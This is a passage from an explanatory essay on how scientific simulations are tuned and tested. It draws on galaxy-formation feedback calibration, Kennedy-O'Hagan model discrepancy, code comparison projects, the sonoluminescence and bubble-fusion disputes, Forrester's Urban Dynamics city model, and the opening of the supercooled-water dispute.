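A galaxy that takes in 11 solar masses of gas a year forms one solar mass of stars a year if $\eta$, the mass of gas expelled per unit mass of stars formed, is 10, and 1.8 if $\eta$ is 5. The program can calculate the inflow, which is set by gravity. But $\eta$ depends on how much of the energy escapes from the dense gas around young stars, a process on scales more than a thousand times smaller than the program can resolve. The number of stars in a simulated galaxy is therefore partly an input. A few lines of reasoning are enough to show this, but it would be hard to see in the output of a finished run.

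### How the EAGLE team tuned its rules

Crain, Schaye and colleagues (2015) describe the calibration in *The EAGLE simulations of galaxy formation*. The main target was the number of galaxies of each stellar mass in a given volume of space, called the galaxy count here. The team also required realistic sizes for disc galaxies and matched the masses of the black holes at galaxies' centres.

| Quantity | What it controls | How the team set it |
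|---|---|---|
| $f$, the supernova energy | how many stars form, mostly in smaller galaxies | tuned to the galaxy count and to sizes |
| A viscosity number | the galaxy mass at which black holes begin to matter | tuned to the galaxy count |
| The share of a black hole's radiated energy that heats gas | black-hole masses | kept at 15 per cent from an earlier project, because it still matched observed masses |
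| The temperature rise in each burst of black-hole heating | the gas in groups and clusters of galaxies | 320 million degrees in the standard model, varied in others |

The rule for how fast dense gas turns into stars needed less tuning, because astronomers have measured that rate on the scales the program can resolve.

In the standard model, $f$ is not a single number:

$$f = 0.3 + \frac{2.7}{1 + \left(\dfrac{Z}{0.1\,Z_\odot}\right)^{0.87}\left(\dfrac{n}{0.67}\right)^{-0.87}}$$

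Here $Z$ is the share of elements heavier than helium in the gas, $Z_\odot$ is the Sun's share and $n$ is the number of hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre where the stars form. Heavy elements help gas radiate heat away, so $f$ falls as $Z$ rises. For gas with the Sun's composition and $n = 0.67$, $f$ is 0.62. If the gas is ten times denser, $f$ is 1.65, so the program supplies more energy than the supernovae release.

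The dependence on density mainly corrects an error in the program. Dense gas loses energy too quickly even under the 32-million-degree rule, and the extra energy makes up for this.

Crain and colleagues arrived at this rule after trying three simpler ones. All four versions started from the same initial conditions, and the team adjusted the viscosity number in each to suit its supernova rule.

| What $f$ depends on | Viscosity number, relative to the standard model | Galaxy count | Sizes of disc galaxies |
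|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 1) | 1,000 | matches | too compact |
| The speeds of nearby dark matter | 100 | matches | too compact |
| Heavy elements | 100 | matches | too compact |
| Heavy elements and density (standard model) | 1 | matches | match |

"Matches" means that the number of galaxies of a given mass was within a factor of about two of the observed number, comparable to the uncertainty in the observed masses. Before this study, many groups had taken agreement with the observed galaxy count as a sign of success without checking sizes. The four models show that the count alone was not enough, because it did not distinguish between them.

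### Two settings and one observation

A made-up example shows how settings compensate for each other. Suppose a model of a group of galaxies has two settings, the strength of stellar feedback $s$ and of black-hole feedback $b$. It predicts what percentage of the group's ordinary matter ends up as stars and what percentage stays behind as gas, while feedback expels the rest:

$$\text{stars} = 20 - 4s - 2b, \qquad \text{gas} = 80 - 10s - 15b$$

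Astronomers find that stars make up 10 per cent. Many pairs of settings fit.

| $s$ | $b$ | Stars (%) | Gas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Measuring the gas would help to choose between the four pairs, but measuring the stars more precisely would not, because all four predict the same figure for them. If the gas measurement gives 45 per cent, only the pair $s = 2$, $b = 1$ fits. The EAGLE project used the sizes of galaxies to make this kind of choice.

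### When the model itself is wrong

So far the example assumes that the right settings would give the right answers. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan dropped this assumption in 2001 in what has become the standard formulation:

$$\text{observation} = \text{model output} + \text{model discrepancy} + \text{measurement error}$$

The model discrepancy is the difference between reality and the model's output at its best settings. Unlike measurement error, it does not shrink when astronomers observe more objects.

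Suppose that the true settings are still $s = 2$ and $b = 1$, but the model leaves out a process that expels another 10 per cent of the matter. Real groups then contain 35 per cent gas, whereas the model gives 45 per cent at the true settings. A modeller who ignores this discrepancy and tunes the model to give 10 per cent stars and 35 per cent gas gets $s = 1.5$ and $b = 2$. These settings fit the observations perfectly, but they make the black-hole feedback, and every prediction proportional to it, twice as large as it should be.

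More data make the mistake harder to notice. If the gas measurement for one group is uncertain by 4 percentage points, the average over 100 groups is uncertain by 0.4. The modeller would report $b = 2.00 \pm 0.04$, which is 25 standard errors from the truth. A modeller who allowed for a discrepancy of about 10 percentage points in the gas would report $b = 2 \pm 1$, which is less precise, but its stated uncertainty covers the error.

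The two measurements cannot show how large the discrepancy is, because a change in the settings can always have the same effect on them. The estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as finer simulations of a small region or a calculation of what the program gets wrong. The EAGLE team had such a calculation for the lost supernova energy but corrected the error by raising $f$, so the fitted $f$ is probably higher than the real efficiency of supernovae. Schaye and colleagues warn that someone unaware of such losses might wrongly conclude that another physical process is at work.

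Tuning reveals a discrepancy when no settings fit all the measurements. In the example, this would happen if a third measurement depended only on $b$ and contradicted the fitted value of 2. *Emulator-Based Inference of Cosmological Subgrid Models* (Ramachandra, Frontiere and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in a different set of simulations. Weak black-hole feedback reproduced how gas density changes with distance from the centre of massive galaxy clusters. Strong feedback fitted the total share of gas better, but left too little gas in the inner regions. The fault could lie in the feedback rule or in one of the measurements.

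### What tuned data can no longer test

A match with the data used for tuning is weak evidence, as with the boiling time of the simulated pan of water. Once the example model has 10 per cent stars, its settings can produce any gas share between 5 and 55 per cent, so the modeller would have found a fit for any measurement in that range. Only a value outside it, such as 70 per cent, could have counted against the model. The gas measurement therefore gave the model a little support by falling inside the range, and the modeller used it to choose the settings. Citing the good fit to the gas as confirmation of those settings counts the same measurement twice.

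Schaye and colleagues accept this and do not present the galaxy count as a prediction. They compared EAGLE with observations they had not used for tuning. The simulation did well on the share of galaxies that have stopped forming stars, the relation between a galaxy's mass and its rotation, and the amounts of carbon and oxygen in the gas between galaxies. It did less well on heavy elements, whose abundance did not fall steeply enough towards small galaxies, and on galaxy clusters, which contained too much gas at too high a temperature.

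Some of these tests were more independent of the calibration than others. Crain and colleagues did not tune to galaxies' star formation rates, but they looked at them throughout the calibration and so do not call their predictions of these rates blind. The predicted rates were still up to a factor of two too low for low-mass galaxies. Other observations follow partly from the tuned ones. For example, a simulation with the right galaxy masses will tend to get the total starlight of a cluster about right. Schaye and colleagues admit that it is not always clear which observations are unrelated to the calibration.

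The team found that stronger bursts of black-hole heating (a billion degrees instead of 320 million) resolved the gas discrepancy in groups of galaxies, but not in clusters. The gas in groups was a test of the standard model, but it cannot be a fresh test of the version with stronger heating, which the team chose because it fitted that gas.

An untuned match is not always better evidence than a tuned one, because it can come from luck or from errors that cancel. The simplest of the four EAGLE rules gave every star only the energy of its supernovae, so that energy was not tuned. The rule reproduced the galaxy count, which the team had no reason to expect, but its stars formed much too early and its galaxies were too compact.

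### Gas that the tuning did not cover

Later projects tuned to gas from the start. Bigwood, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The kinetic Sunyaev Zeldovich effect as a benchmark for AGN feedback models*, describe how two of them, BAHAMAS and FLAMINGO, adjusted their feedback to match the galaxy count and X-ray measurements of the amount of hot gas in nearby groups and clusters. FLAMINGO also includes versions in which its makers deliberately lowered the gas measurements, by as much as eight times their uncertainty, and retuned the feedback to match while keeping the galaxy count the same.

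The next test used the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. When this light passes through moving gas, electrons scatter some of it and change its temperature very slightly, in proportion to the number of electrons and their speed towards or away from us. This is the kinetic Sunyaev–Zel'dovich effect. It is far too faint to see around one ordinary galaxy, so astronomers combine the signals of many galaxies. X-rays come mainly from the dense, hot gas near the centre of a group, but with this effect astronomers can also detect cooler, thinner gas far out, where feedback would have pushed it.

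Bigwood and colleagues compared these measurements with several simulations, using simulated galaxies whose surroundings had the same mass as those of the observed galaxies. The standard feedback models, including those of FLAMINGO and BAHAMAS, differed from the measurements by more than three standard errors. The strong-feedback versions of FLAMINGO and BAHAMAS, and a third project, SIMBA, agreed with the measurements to within two standard errors.

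Gas content differs considerably between the simulations. In groups of about 18 trillion solar masses, the standard FLAMINGO run keeps 42 per cent of the ordinary matter they would have at the universe's average share. The strongest version keeps 32 per cent, as does SIMBA, which was not tuned to any measurement of gas.

Qu, Ried Guachalla and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Kinematic Sunyaev–Zel'dovich Measurements Across Halo Mass and Redshift*, then measured the effect around 2.4 million galaxies, with a signal 18 times larger than the noise. They too found that feedback expels gas more efficiently than an earlier simulation-based description predicted. Inferring the gas from the signal still depends on simulations, because the team uses simulated galaxies to estimate, to within about 10 per cent, how well it can reconstruct each galaxy's speed.

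By autumn 2026 the evidence against the tuned models was less clear. Khalil, Finoguenov and colleagues (2026), in *eROSITA cosmology with galaxy groups*, measured X-rays from 25 nearby groups. They found that hot gas makes up 4.3 per cent of the mass in the inner region, where X-ray measurements are easiest, and 5.8 per cent out to a larger radius. Across the universe, ordinary matter makes up about 16 per cent of all matter. Standard FLAMINGO and BAHAMAS came closest to the measured gas fractions, while the strong-feedback versions of FLAMINGO differed from them by 2.5 to 8 standard errors. The larger radius is a better test, because modellers usually tune to gas in the inner region. But Khalil and colleagues had to assume a temperature for the gas, and they note that treating each group as having one temperature and composition can shift the inferred gas mass by up to 30 per cent.

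Liu, Seljak and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Independent Measurement of Baryon Gas Fractions through Galaxy-Galaxy Lensing*, again used the microwave signal to measure the gas, but they measured the total mass around the same galaxies directly, from how much its gravity bends the light of more distant galaxies, and divided the gas by that total. Of six simulations, standard FLAMINGO came closest to the measured gas fractions, which counts against the conclusion Bigwood and colleagues drew from the same kind of signal. Liu and colleagues call their method model-independent because they assume no shape for the gas, but they use simulations to correct for the telescope's blurring.

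The disagreement also matters for cosmology, because feedback spreads matter out and cosmologists have to allow for this when they measure how clumpy the universe is. A simulation with the wrong feedback can bias their results.

### Tuned and untuned matches

COLIBRE, a newer project from many of the EAGLE researchers, took a different approach to gas. The team tuned the simulation to the number and sizes of galaxies and left the gas in haloes as a prediction. EAGLE's makers had tuned by hand, according to Schaye (2025) in *The COLIBRE project*, whereas the COLIBRE team used machine learning, as FLAMINGO's makers had. *COLIBRE* (2025) reports that the team ran about 200 small simulations with different values of up to four parameters, then used the results to train an emulator, a statistical model that predicts what the simulation would give for untried values.

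Davies, Schaye and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of feedback on the baryonic content of haloes*, compared the predicted gas with observations. One version of COLIBRE agreed very well with the older X-ray data to which FLAMINGO had been fitted. This is some evidence that COLIBRE's feedback rules resemble what happens in nature, because the simulation could have failed to match those data. FLAMINGO's agreement with the same data is weaker evidence for its own rules, because it is largely a result of the tuning.

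The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because a coarser version tuned to the same galaxies had less gas and fell below the same data. Davies and colleagues explain that when particles are heavier, each burst from a black hole carries more energy and drives gas out more effectively. So a match at one resolution may depend partly on that resolution. A third version, in which black holes also launch jets, had less gas too, which brought it closer to the microwave measurements and some newer X-ray results but further from the older X-ray data. All these versions produce realistic galaxies, so the galaxy data still don't determine how much gas there is, as in the made-up example.

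Calibration can still make a simulation more useful. For studying how feedback spreads matter through the universe, a simulation tuned to the correct amount of gas may be better than an untuned one that gets the amount wrong. The tuned simulation gives no evidence that its rules are right, but it may be reliable for quantities that depend mainly on the gas. That reliability depends on the data used for tuning. Davies and colleagues find that the assumptions used to convert X-ray measurements into gas amounts usually cause larger errors than the measurements do. If the older X-ray figures are too high, FLAMINGO's standard version contains the same error.

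The microwave measurements may soon stop being an independent test, because Qu and colleagues propose their own measurements as targets for tuning feedback in future simulations.

### When different codes agree

Researchers also gain confidence in a simulation when other programs give the same result. *The Cosmic Code Comparison Project* explains that they need such comparisons because success on problems with exact solutions does not easily translate into accuracy on a realistic universe. *Robustness of Cosmological Simulations I* tested six codes on one such problem, the collapse of a flat sheet of matter, and only one followed the late stages correctly. But this failure caused no significant errors in the other codes' realistic cosmological runs.

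The Santa Barbara cluster project, published in 1999, was an early large comparison of simulation codes. Twelve codes simulated the same galaxy cluster from the same starting state, without star formation, feedback or loss of heat by radiation. They agreed to about 10 per cent on the cluster's temperature and share of gas, and to within a factor of two on its X-ray brightness if they resolved the centre well enough. But at the centre, codes that divide space into cells tended to produce hotter, thinner gas than codes that follow particles. Later researchers traced this difference largely to how much each method lets the gas mix. The majority result among the twelve would therefore have depended on how many groups used each method.

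AGORA, a project that began in the 2010s, compares codes on single galaxies, where subgrid rules matter much more. In one study, nine codes started from the same disc of gas and stars, with the same heating and cooling package and closely matched rules for star formation and supernovae. The codes agreed on most properties of the disc, often to within a few tens of per cent, but the masses of newly formed clumps of stars differed by up to a factor of three. Differences between the codes usually had less effect than how each group implemented the shared supernova rule.

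Agreement between simulation codes supports a result to the extent that their errors are independent. If three codes each have an independent one-in-five chance of making the gas too hot, all three will do so in one comparison out of 125 on average. If the error instead comes from a table of cooling rates that they share, and is just as likely, all three will make it one time in five.

The philosopher Marie Gueguen objects that making code comparisons easier to interpret also makes agreement between the codes weaker evidence. If the codes differ in their equations, subgrid rules and resolution, nobody can tell what causes a disagreement, or whether an agreement is more than errors cancelling out. To make the comparison interpretable, the organisers have to make the codes more alike, as AGORA did, but a result that appears in all of them may then come from the parts they share.

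Khalil and colleagues found that standard FLAMINGO and standard BAHAMAS both fitted their gas measurements. The second fit adds little to the first, because both projects use the same basic scheme for heating gas with black holes, and their makers tuned both to X-ray measurements of gas in galaxy groups and clusters.

One reply is that comparing codes can rule out particular errors without certifying the codes as a whole. Helen Meskhidze, a philosopher who helped to compare two codes for dark matter whose particles collide with one another, argues that similarity between codes is an advantage when researchers want to check one component. If everything else is nearly the same, any difference in the results points to that component. Researchers comparing collapsing-star codes found a blurred density drop in one program this way.

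Smeenk and Gallagher (2020) argue in *Validating the Universe in a Box* that agreement within a diverse set of simulations is not enough to establish validity. They propose that researchers instead isolate possible sources of error and reduce them one by one. According to Yetman's summary in *Annotated bibliography* (2023), R. G. Hudson makes a related point about evidence for dark matter, that agreement between different methods matters when researchers choose the additional method to settle a particular doubt.

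This answers much of Gueguen's objection, but only for errors that someone has thought of. The three simpler EAGLE rules agreed on the galaxy count, and more such agreement would not have revealed what was wrong with them. The team found the fault by comparing the sizes of simulated and real galaxies, and then working out on paper how quickly heated gas loses its energy.

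## Bubble fusion and a model city: when results follow the investigators' choices

The galaxy modellers published which numbers they had adjusted and which observations they had fitted them to, so readers could discount the matches that came from tuning. Kadanoff also criticised simulations whose results depended largely on a choice the investigator had made without a measurement to support it. Two of his examples were a claim of nuclear fusion in a flask of liquid and a computer model of a city.

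### A flash too short for its bubble

Sound can make a gas bubble in water glow. In 1989 Felipe Gaitan, a graduate student at the University of Mississippi, removed most of the dissolved air from a flask of water and filled it with sound pitched at or above the limit of human hearing. A single bubble stayed trapped and gave off a greenish light. He could see it with the naked eye when he dimmed the room. Researchers call this single-bubble sonoluminescence.

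*Single-bubble sonoluminescence* (Brenner, Hilgenfeldt and Lohse, 2002) describes the cycle. When the sound wave lowers the pressure, the bubble swells to a radius of about 50 micrometres. When the pressure rises again, water rushes in and crushes the bubble to a radius of about half a micrometre, reducing its volume about a millionfold. The gas heats up and emits a flash of light, and the cycle repeats 20,000 to 40,000 times a second.

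A short calculation gives a rough temperature. Early in the collapse, heat escapes into the water fast enough to keep the gas cool. Once the bubble has shrunk past its resting radius of about 5 micrometres, the collapse is too quick for that. For argon, the gas that mostly fills a glowing air bubble, compression without heat loss gives

$$T \approx T_0\left(\frac{R_0}{R}\right)^2$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $R_0$ the resting radius and $R$ the smallest radius. With 300 kelvins, 5 micrometres and half a micrometre, the result is 30,000 kelvins, several times hotter than the surface of the Sun but far too cool for nuclear fusion.

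In the early 1990s a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured the flash and concluded that it lasted less than 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). This was puzzling because sound takes about 500 picoseconds to cross the crushed bubble, and the bubble should stay small and hot for at least that long. The light therefore seemed to come from something faster than the collapse.

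Three groups independently proposed that a shock wave starts near the bubble's wall and converges on its centre. The shock would heat only a tiny region for a very short time, which would explain the brief flash. In simulations published in 1993, the temperature at the centre approached 100 million kelvins.

The earliest simulations left out viscosity and heat conduction. Both smooth abrupt changes in a gas, so omitting them made the shock too strong. Without smoothing, the equations give an infinite temperature at the point where the shock converges. The finite temperature that the simulation produces then depends on whatever stops the rise, which may be just the size of the grid cells.

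In 1996 Vi Vuong and Andrew Szeri simulated the bubble with viscosity and heat conduction included, and their results cast doubt on the shock. One reason is that heat leaks out through the bubble's wall, so the outer gas is cooler than the gas at the centre. Sound travels faster in hot gas, so the front of an inward-moving wave runs ahead of its rear, whereas a shock forms only when the rear catches up.

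Kadanoff judged this simulation essentially correct, but it changed few minds. Physicists kept proposing exotic sources for the light, including electrical breakdown of the gas and a quantum effect of empty space. Kadanoff was disappointed that simulation had done almost nothing to weed out wrong ideas. But the physicists' reluctance was understandable, because the new simulation could not explain the measured flash of under 50 picoseconds, and that measurement seemed more trustworthy than any calculation of conditions inside the bubble. In the solar neutrino dispute, modellers had an independent check from sound waves in the Sun, but nobody had an equivalent for the bubble.

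An experiment in 1997 settled the matter by timing single photons over many flashes to build up the shape of an average flash. The flashes lasted from about 60 picoseconds to more than 250, and they were longer when the liquid held more dissolved gas or the sound was stronger. The shortest were close to the old limit, but the longer ones did not require a mechanism much faster than the collapse.

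Researchers now attribute the light mainly to gas heated and partly ionised by the collapse. According to Brenner and colleagues, shocks do not seem to play a prominent role, and estimates of the peak temperature have fallen from 100 million kelvins to around 10,000. Later modellers added water vapour, which lowers the temperature further because breaking up its molecules takes energy. The simulations in *Sonochemical effects on single-bubble sonoluminescence* produce shocks only in strongly driven xenon bubbles.

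The shock simulations would have passed Kadanoff's internal check. They gave a continuous account of the process from the bubble's collapse to the flash, and they agreed with the best measurement available. However, the modellers had left out the two processes most likely to weaken the shock, and that measurement was misleading.

### Fusion at ten times the pressure

In March 2002 Rusi Taleyarkhan and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reported signs of nuclear fusion in collapsing bubbles. They used acetone made with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce either a neutron or tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The team reported detecting both, but neither when they repeated the experiment with ordinary acetone.

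They also simulated a bubble and obtained temperatures of one to ten million kelvins. They wrote that the simulations "supported the observed data". But the sound in the experiment was too weak to produce such temperatures in the simulation, so they had raised the driving pressure about tenfold. They justified this by saying that the bubbles collapsed in clusters, where the outer bubbles could concentrate pressure on the inner ones.

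Such concentration is physically possible, and the team stated the increase openly. The trouble was that the factor of ten came from neither a measurement nor a controlled calculation. A factor of two or fifty might have been just as reasonable, and the simulated temperature depends on it. Fusion in turn depends very steeply on temperature. For deuterium, the rate at which a given pair of nuclei fuses varies roughly as

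$$\text{rate} \propto T^{-2/3}\,e^{-42.5/T^{1/3}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature in millions of kelvins. Between one and ten million kelvins, the range the team gave, the rate rises more than a billionfold.

The run could not support the experiment, because the team had chosen a factor that made the bubble hot. Nor could a run have refuted it, since the team could have blamed the factor and raised it if the simulated bubble had stayed too cool. A useful calculation would have needed an independent estimate of the pressure inside a cluster, or at least a series of runs to find which factors lead to fusion. Kadanoff thought that neither the team nor the journal's editors should have let the simulation into print.

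Two other physicists at Oak Ridge, Dan Shapira and Michael Saltmarsh, repeated the experiment with the same apparatus but a larger neutron detector and better electronics. They found no neutrons linked to the flashes. They calculated that any neutrons they might have missed were at least ten thousand times too few to account for the reported tritium. Taleyarkhan's team disputed this, but their claim of fusion has not won general acceptance.

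In 2008 a committee at Purdue University in Indiana, where Taleyarkhan had moved, upheld two of a dozen allegations of misconduct against him. It found that he had arranged for a student who had contributed little to be named as an author of a paper reporting a successful repeat of the experiment. It also found that he had described this repeat as independent confirmation, although he had been closely involved in it. The committee did not find that he had invented data, and neither finding concerned the 2002 experiment or its simulation. Taleyarkhan rejected the findings and appealed without success. The case against the simulation rests on the factor of ten and does not depend on the misconduct findings.

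### A city in nine boxes

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped invent the memory used in early digital computers and later simulated companies. In 1968 John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, moved into the office next to his, and their conversations led to Forrester's book *Urban Dynamics* (1969).

In the model, a city is a fixed area of land in an unlimited environment. Forrester described it with nine quantities, which he called levels. Three were for businesses (new, mature and declining), three for housing (premium, worker and underemployed) and three for people (managers and professionals, labour, and the underemployed, who include the unemployed and people in unskilled jobs). Twenty-two rates, such as construction, ageing and migration, raise or lower the levels. The program updates each level in small steps of time, as in the simulated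 pan of water. For the housing of the poorest group, $H$, one step is

$$H^{\text{new}} = H + \Delta t\,(F + P - D)$$

where $F$ is the worker housing that has aged into this category each year, $P$ is what a public programme builds and $D$ is what is demolished. Forrester assumed that such a building normally lasts 50 years, so $D$ is normally 2 per cent of $H$ a year.

A run starts with mostly empty land and covers 250 years. The city grows until it has filled its land, and then its buildings age. Older business premises hold fewer jobs and older housing holds more people, so the city ends up with more poor residents than it has jobs for.

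Forrester then tested four common programmes on the stagnant model city: jobs for the underemployed, job training, federal money and low-cost housing. He reported in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) that they ranged from useless to harmful. He recommended demolishing part of the old low-income housing and giving the land to businesses that create jobs.

Migration is the main reason for this result. Forrester multiplied several factors, including housing, jobs and public spending, to get the city's attractiveness to poor people elsewhere. If a programme raises the jobs factor by 20 per cent, people move in until another factor has fallen by about 17 per cent, since 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1. The city is then no more attractive than before, and its residents are on the whole no better off. One can therefore derive much of the result by hand from the assumption that people move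 freely and the world outside never changes. The computer added the timing, the sizes of the effects and the consequences of demolition.

Forrester defended this way of working by pointing out that politicians who pass a housing law already rely on a model, the one in their heads, which is vague and changes during a conversation. Writing a program forces people to state their assumptions so that others can dispute them. In his experience, people usually describe the parts of a system fairly well but misjudge how the parts will behave together, which a computer can work out reliably. His argument about cities is close to the claim Kadanoff made three decades later about internal checks in simulations of stars, and it has the same limit, since the assumptions may be false.

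### Changing the border and the score

While at the University of Illinois in Urbana, Kadanoff formed a group because the model's conclusions conflicted with his "political prejudices", as he recalled in his Newton Medal text. The group showed how to reach opposite conclusions by changing the model's focus and the criteria for judging its results.

In *Public Policy Conclusions from Urban Growth Models* (1972), Kadanoff and a colleague tested training, job provision and slum clearance in three models. In Forrester's original model, only clearance reduced urban poverty. They then extended it to all the central cities in the country, with people moving between them. In this version, clearance and training both worked, but job provision did not. When they rebuilt the model to simulate the national economy, including the suburbs, job provision could reduce poverty.

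The reversal was partial, since clearance still worked in the second model and job provision worked only after a complete revision. These results don't show that the third model was right. But a programme's effect clearly depended on where the modellers drew the border, and someone who read only the original results could not have known how much.

A made-up example shows why the border matters. Suppose a city has 100,000 underemployed people and 60,000 jobs for them. If it demolishes housing and 30,000 of them leave, the share with jobs rises from 60 to 86 per cent without any new jobs. The city has improved by its own measure, but there is no improvement if the people who left are also counted, and they have lost their homes. Forrester wrote that a city programme can succeed only if it eventually raises the quality of life in the whole country, but his model contained only one city.

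The choice of criteria has a similar effect. Forrester maintained that the four programmes failed both the city's economy and its poor. Jarzynka (2006), in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester’s Urban Dynamics*, replies that Forrester framed success as avoiding stagnation, and that one could instead ask about minimum living standards or about who gains and who loses from demolition. Kadanoff liked to tell of a British transport model that recommended ending all spending on pedestrian crossings. More elderly people would be killed, and the model counted the resulting savings on pensions as a benefit. He thought the story might be a myth, but a program will optimise for such a goal if nobody has thought to exclude it.

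Other critics questioned the numbers. *A Systemic Shift* notes that Forrester cited no literature for his assumptions, including the 50-year lifetime of poor people's housing. Researchers who varied the inputs found that small changes to a few of them could lead to quite different policies. William Patterson reviewed the book in *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* for the libertarian magazine Reason, whose readers might have welcomed its conclusions. He argued that the resistance to policy Forrester found in cities came from the model, because every quantity in it was part of a feedback loop.

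The model also has defenders. Jarzynka, who favours public housing and admitted her bias against Forrester's conclusions, altered the model to test several of his assumptions. She was surprised by how often his predictions matched evaluations of real housing programmes.

The best chance of a proper test came in 1972, when the US housing department gave Forrester's group about $210,000 to try the model on Lowell, a declining mill town in Massachusetts. Alfeld, who directed the group's urban work, gives its side of the story in *Urban dynamics*. The group changed a few parameters until the model reproduced Lowell's historical growth, but apart from census figures it had almost no data on the town's past housing and jobs. The department's expert committee, which included some of the group's harshest critics, would not accept any relationship in the model without published evidence. Forrester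 replied that the committee was applying the standards of another kind of modelling.

The model ran on a mainframe computer that the committee members could not easily use, so they were unable to test their own ideas. They also did not trust Alfeld's team to interpret the results for them. Lowell's leaders still took up some of the advice. For example, the town refused to turn an empty factory into a school, and six months later a computer company bought it and brought in 1,000 jobs. Alfeld concedes that nobody could separate the model's influence from everything else, but he concludes, "We who worked there know that it did" help. His testimony is sincere, but outsiders can do little more than decide whether to trust him.

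### Honesty, care and undisclosed choices

Kadanoff thought readers must often rely on an investigator's "integrity and care," but an investigator who has both may still make choices that readers never learn about.

Dishonesty means misdescribing what one did. In the Purdue case, the published papers did not reveal how closely Taleyarkhan had been involved in the repeat experiment. Releasing a simulation's code and input files makes some kinds of dishonesty riskier, because others can run the program and compare the output, but it does not protect against lies about where an input came from. Repetition by people who have no stake in the result is a better safeguard, which is why a false claim of independence is so damaging.

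Carelessness means failing to check what one could have checked. The bubble team reported its factor of ten honestly but did not establish that the number was right. Releasing inputs helps most here, because outsiders can change a doubtful number and see whether the result changes. Kadanoff's group could rework Forrester's city because he had published its equations, although he had not justified the numbers in them. Outsiders can also find honest programming errors more easily when they have the code. Reporting failed runs helps too, because readers who learn that a simulation gives a different answer on a finer grid know which step to doubt.

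Undisclosed choices are harder to detect, because each may be reasonable. Suppose a group tries ten plausible settings and each has a one-in-five chance of matching an observation by luck. The chance that at least one matches is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

If the group publishes only the setting that matched, readers will think the probability of a match by luck was 20 per cent, when it was nearly 90. This can happen without anyone lying, because researchers easily forget the versions they abandoned. Listing every trial, including the runs that failed, would fix the problem.

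Fixing the test in advance also limits investigators' freedom to decide what counts as success after seeing the result. In Lowell, the two sides never agreed on which measurements would count for or against the model, so each could keep its opinion whatever the result. If they had chosen measures such as the number of jobs and occupied homes five years later, and recorded both the model's prediction and a forecast made without it, the money might have paid for a useful test of the model.

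This practice suits exploration less well. The Chicago team noticed the collision on the far side of their star while looking for a different trigger, and no rule should have stopped them from pursuing it. But they could have decided how to test the new idea before running the tests. All of these practices also need some honesty, because investigators can leave runs off a list of trials. Still, they would have to lie deliberately to omit a run from a list they claim is complete, whereas without a list they could omit one just by forgetting it.

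Investigators' motives also matter. Kadanoff complained that simulations often yield only what their makers wanted from the beginning, but he began his own work on the city wanting a different answer from Forrester's. Unlike many investigators, he said so. His prejudice helped to expose the weakness of Forrester's model, because it gave him a reason, which Forrester lacked, to test conclusions he might otherwise never have checked.

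### The word "show"

Honest and careful researchers can still mislead readers by overstating their results. Kadanoff objected to the phrase "supercomputer simulations show" and described a more personal temptation to write "we know that" in place of "it would please us if". He feared that scientists who confuse what is possible with what they have proved will eventually lose the public's trust in everything else they report.

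Forrester's claims are an example. In the book, he described his work as the opening of a subject. Two years later, in a paper based on his testimony to Congress, he wrote that the four programmes "were shown to lie between neutral and highly detrimental", whatever criteria were used to judge them. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and his colleague Meadows had overstated how suitable such a model was for making policy.

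It would have been more accurate to say that the four programmes do not help a city if poor people move freely to wherever conditions are better and nothing outside the city changes. The bubble team could have written that deuterium might fuse if the pressure in a cluster were about ten times that of the sound. These claims are less exciting than the originals, but each states the assumption that a critic would need to examine.

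## Supercooled water and an error hidden in the code

The bubble team printed its factor of ten and Forrester published his equations, so critics could see what to attack. Kadanoff also worried about weak steps that nobody outside a project can see. In 2011 two groups of chemists began a dispute over very cold water that involved such a step. It ended seven years later, after one group obtained the other's program and found an error in it.

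### One liquid or two

Clean water can stay liquid tens of degrees below 0 °C, a state called supercooled. In 1976 Austen Angell and Robin Speedy found that water becomes much easier to compress as it cools below −20 °C. Their measurements seemed to point to an abrupt change at about 228 kelvins (−45 °C). But even the purest water freezes almost instantly below about 232 kelvins. Experimenters cannot easily approach from the cold side either, because glassy ice, which has no crystal structure, crystallises when it warms to about 150 kelvins. They call the range between these two temperatures "no man's land".

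In 1992 Peter Poole, Gene Stanley and others proposed, based on simulations, that water has two liquid forms in this range. The molecules would form an open network like that of ice in the low-density form and pack more closely in the high-density form. The two forms would become indistinguishable at a critical point, as water and steam do at 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Above the critical temperature there would be only one liquid, but small regions of it would still fluctuate between the two forms, which would explain the rising compressibility. The proposal could also explain why water is densest at 4 °C and why glassy ice comes in a light and a dense variety.

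Simulators can explore no man's land because their samples contain only a few hundred molecules. Ice starts from a chance cluster, and the smaller the sample, the longer one takes to appear. A simulation also needs a rule for the forces between molecules, and much of the evidence came from ST2, an old model that treats each molecule as a rigid body with two positive and two negative charges. According to Palmer, Poole and colleagues in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*, ST2 water is densest at a temperature 46 degrees too high, because its molecules form an ordered network too readily. This error is convenient here because it moves the suspected transition to warmer conditions, where molecules rearrange faster. The two groups were therefore arguing about how one imperfect model behaves, and that question has a definite answer.

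### Valleys in a landscape

At a fixed temperature and pressure, the density of a small sample keeps changing. Researchers record how often each density occurs and convert the probability $P$ into a free energy

$$F = -k_B T \ln P$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which turns a temperature into an energy. Common states have a low free energy, so a plot of $F$ looks like a landscape in which each valley is a phase, such as a liquid or a crystal. If a ridge between two valleys is $4k_BT$ high, states on the ridge are about 55 times rarer than states at the bottom. A sample seldom crosses such a ridge unaided. Researchers therefore add an artificial force that holds it near each chosen density in turn, and subtract the effect of that force afterwards.

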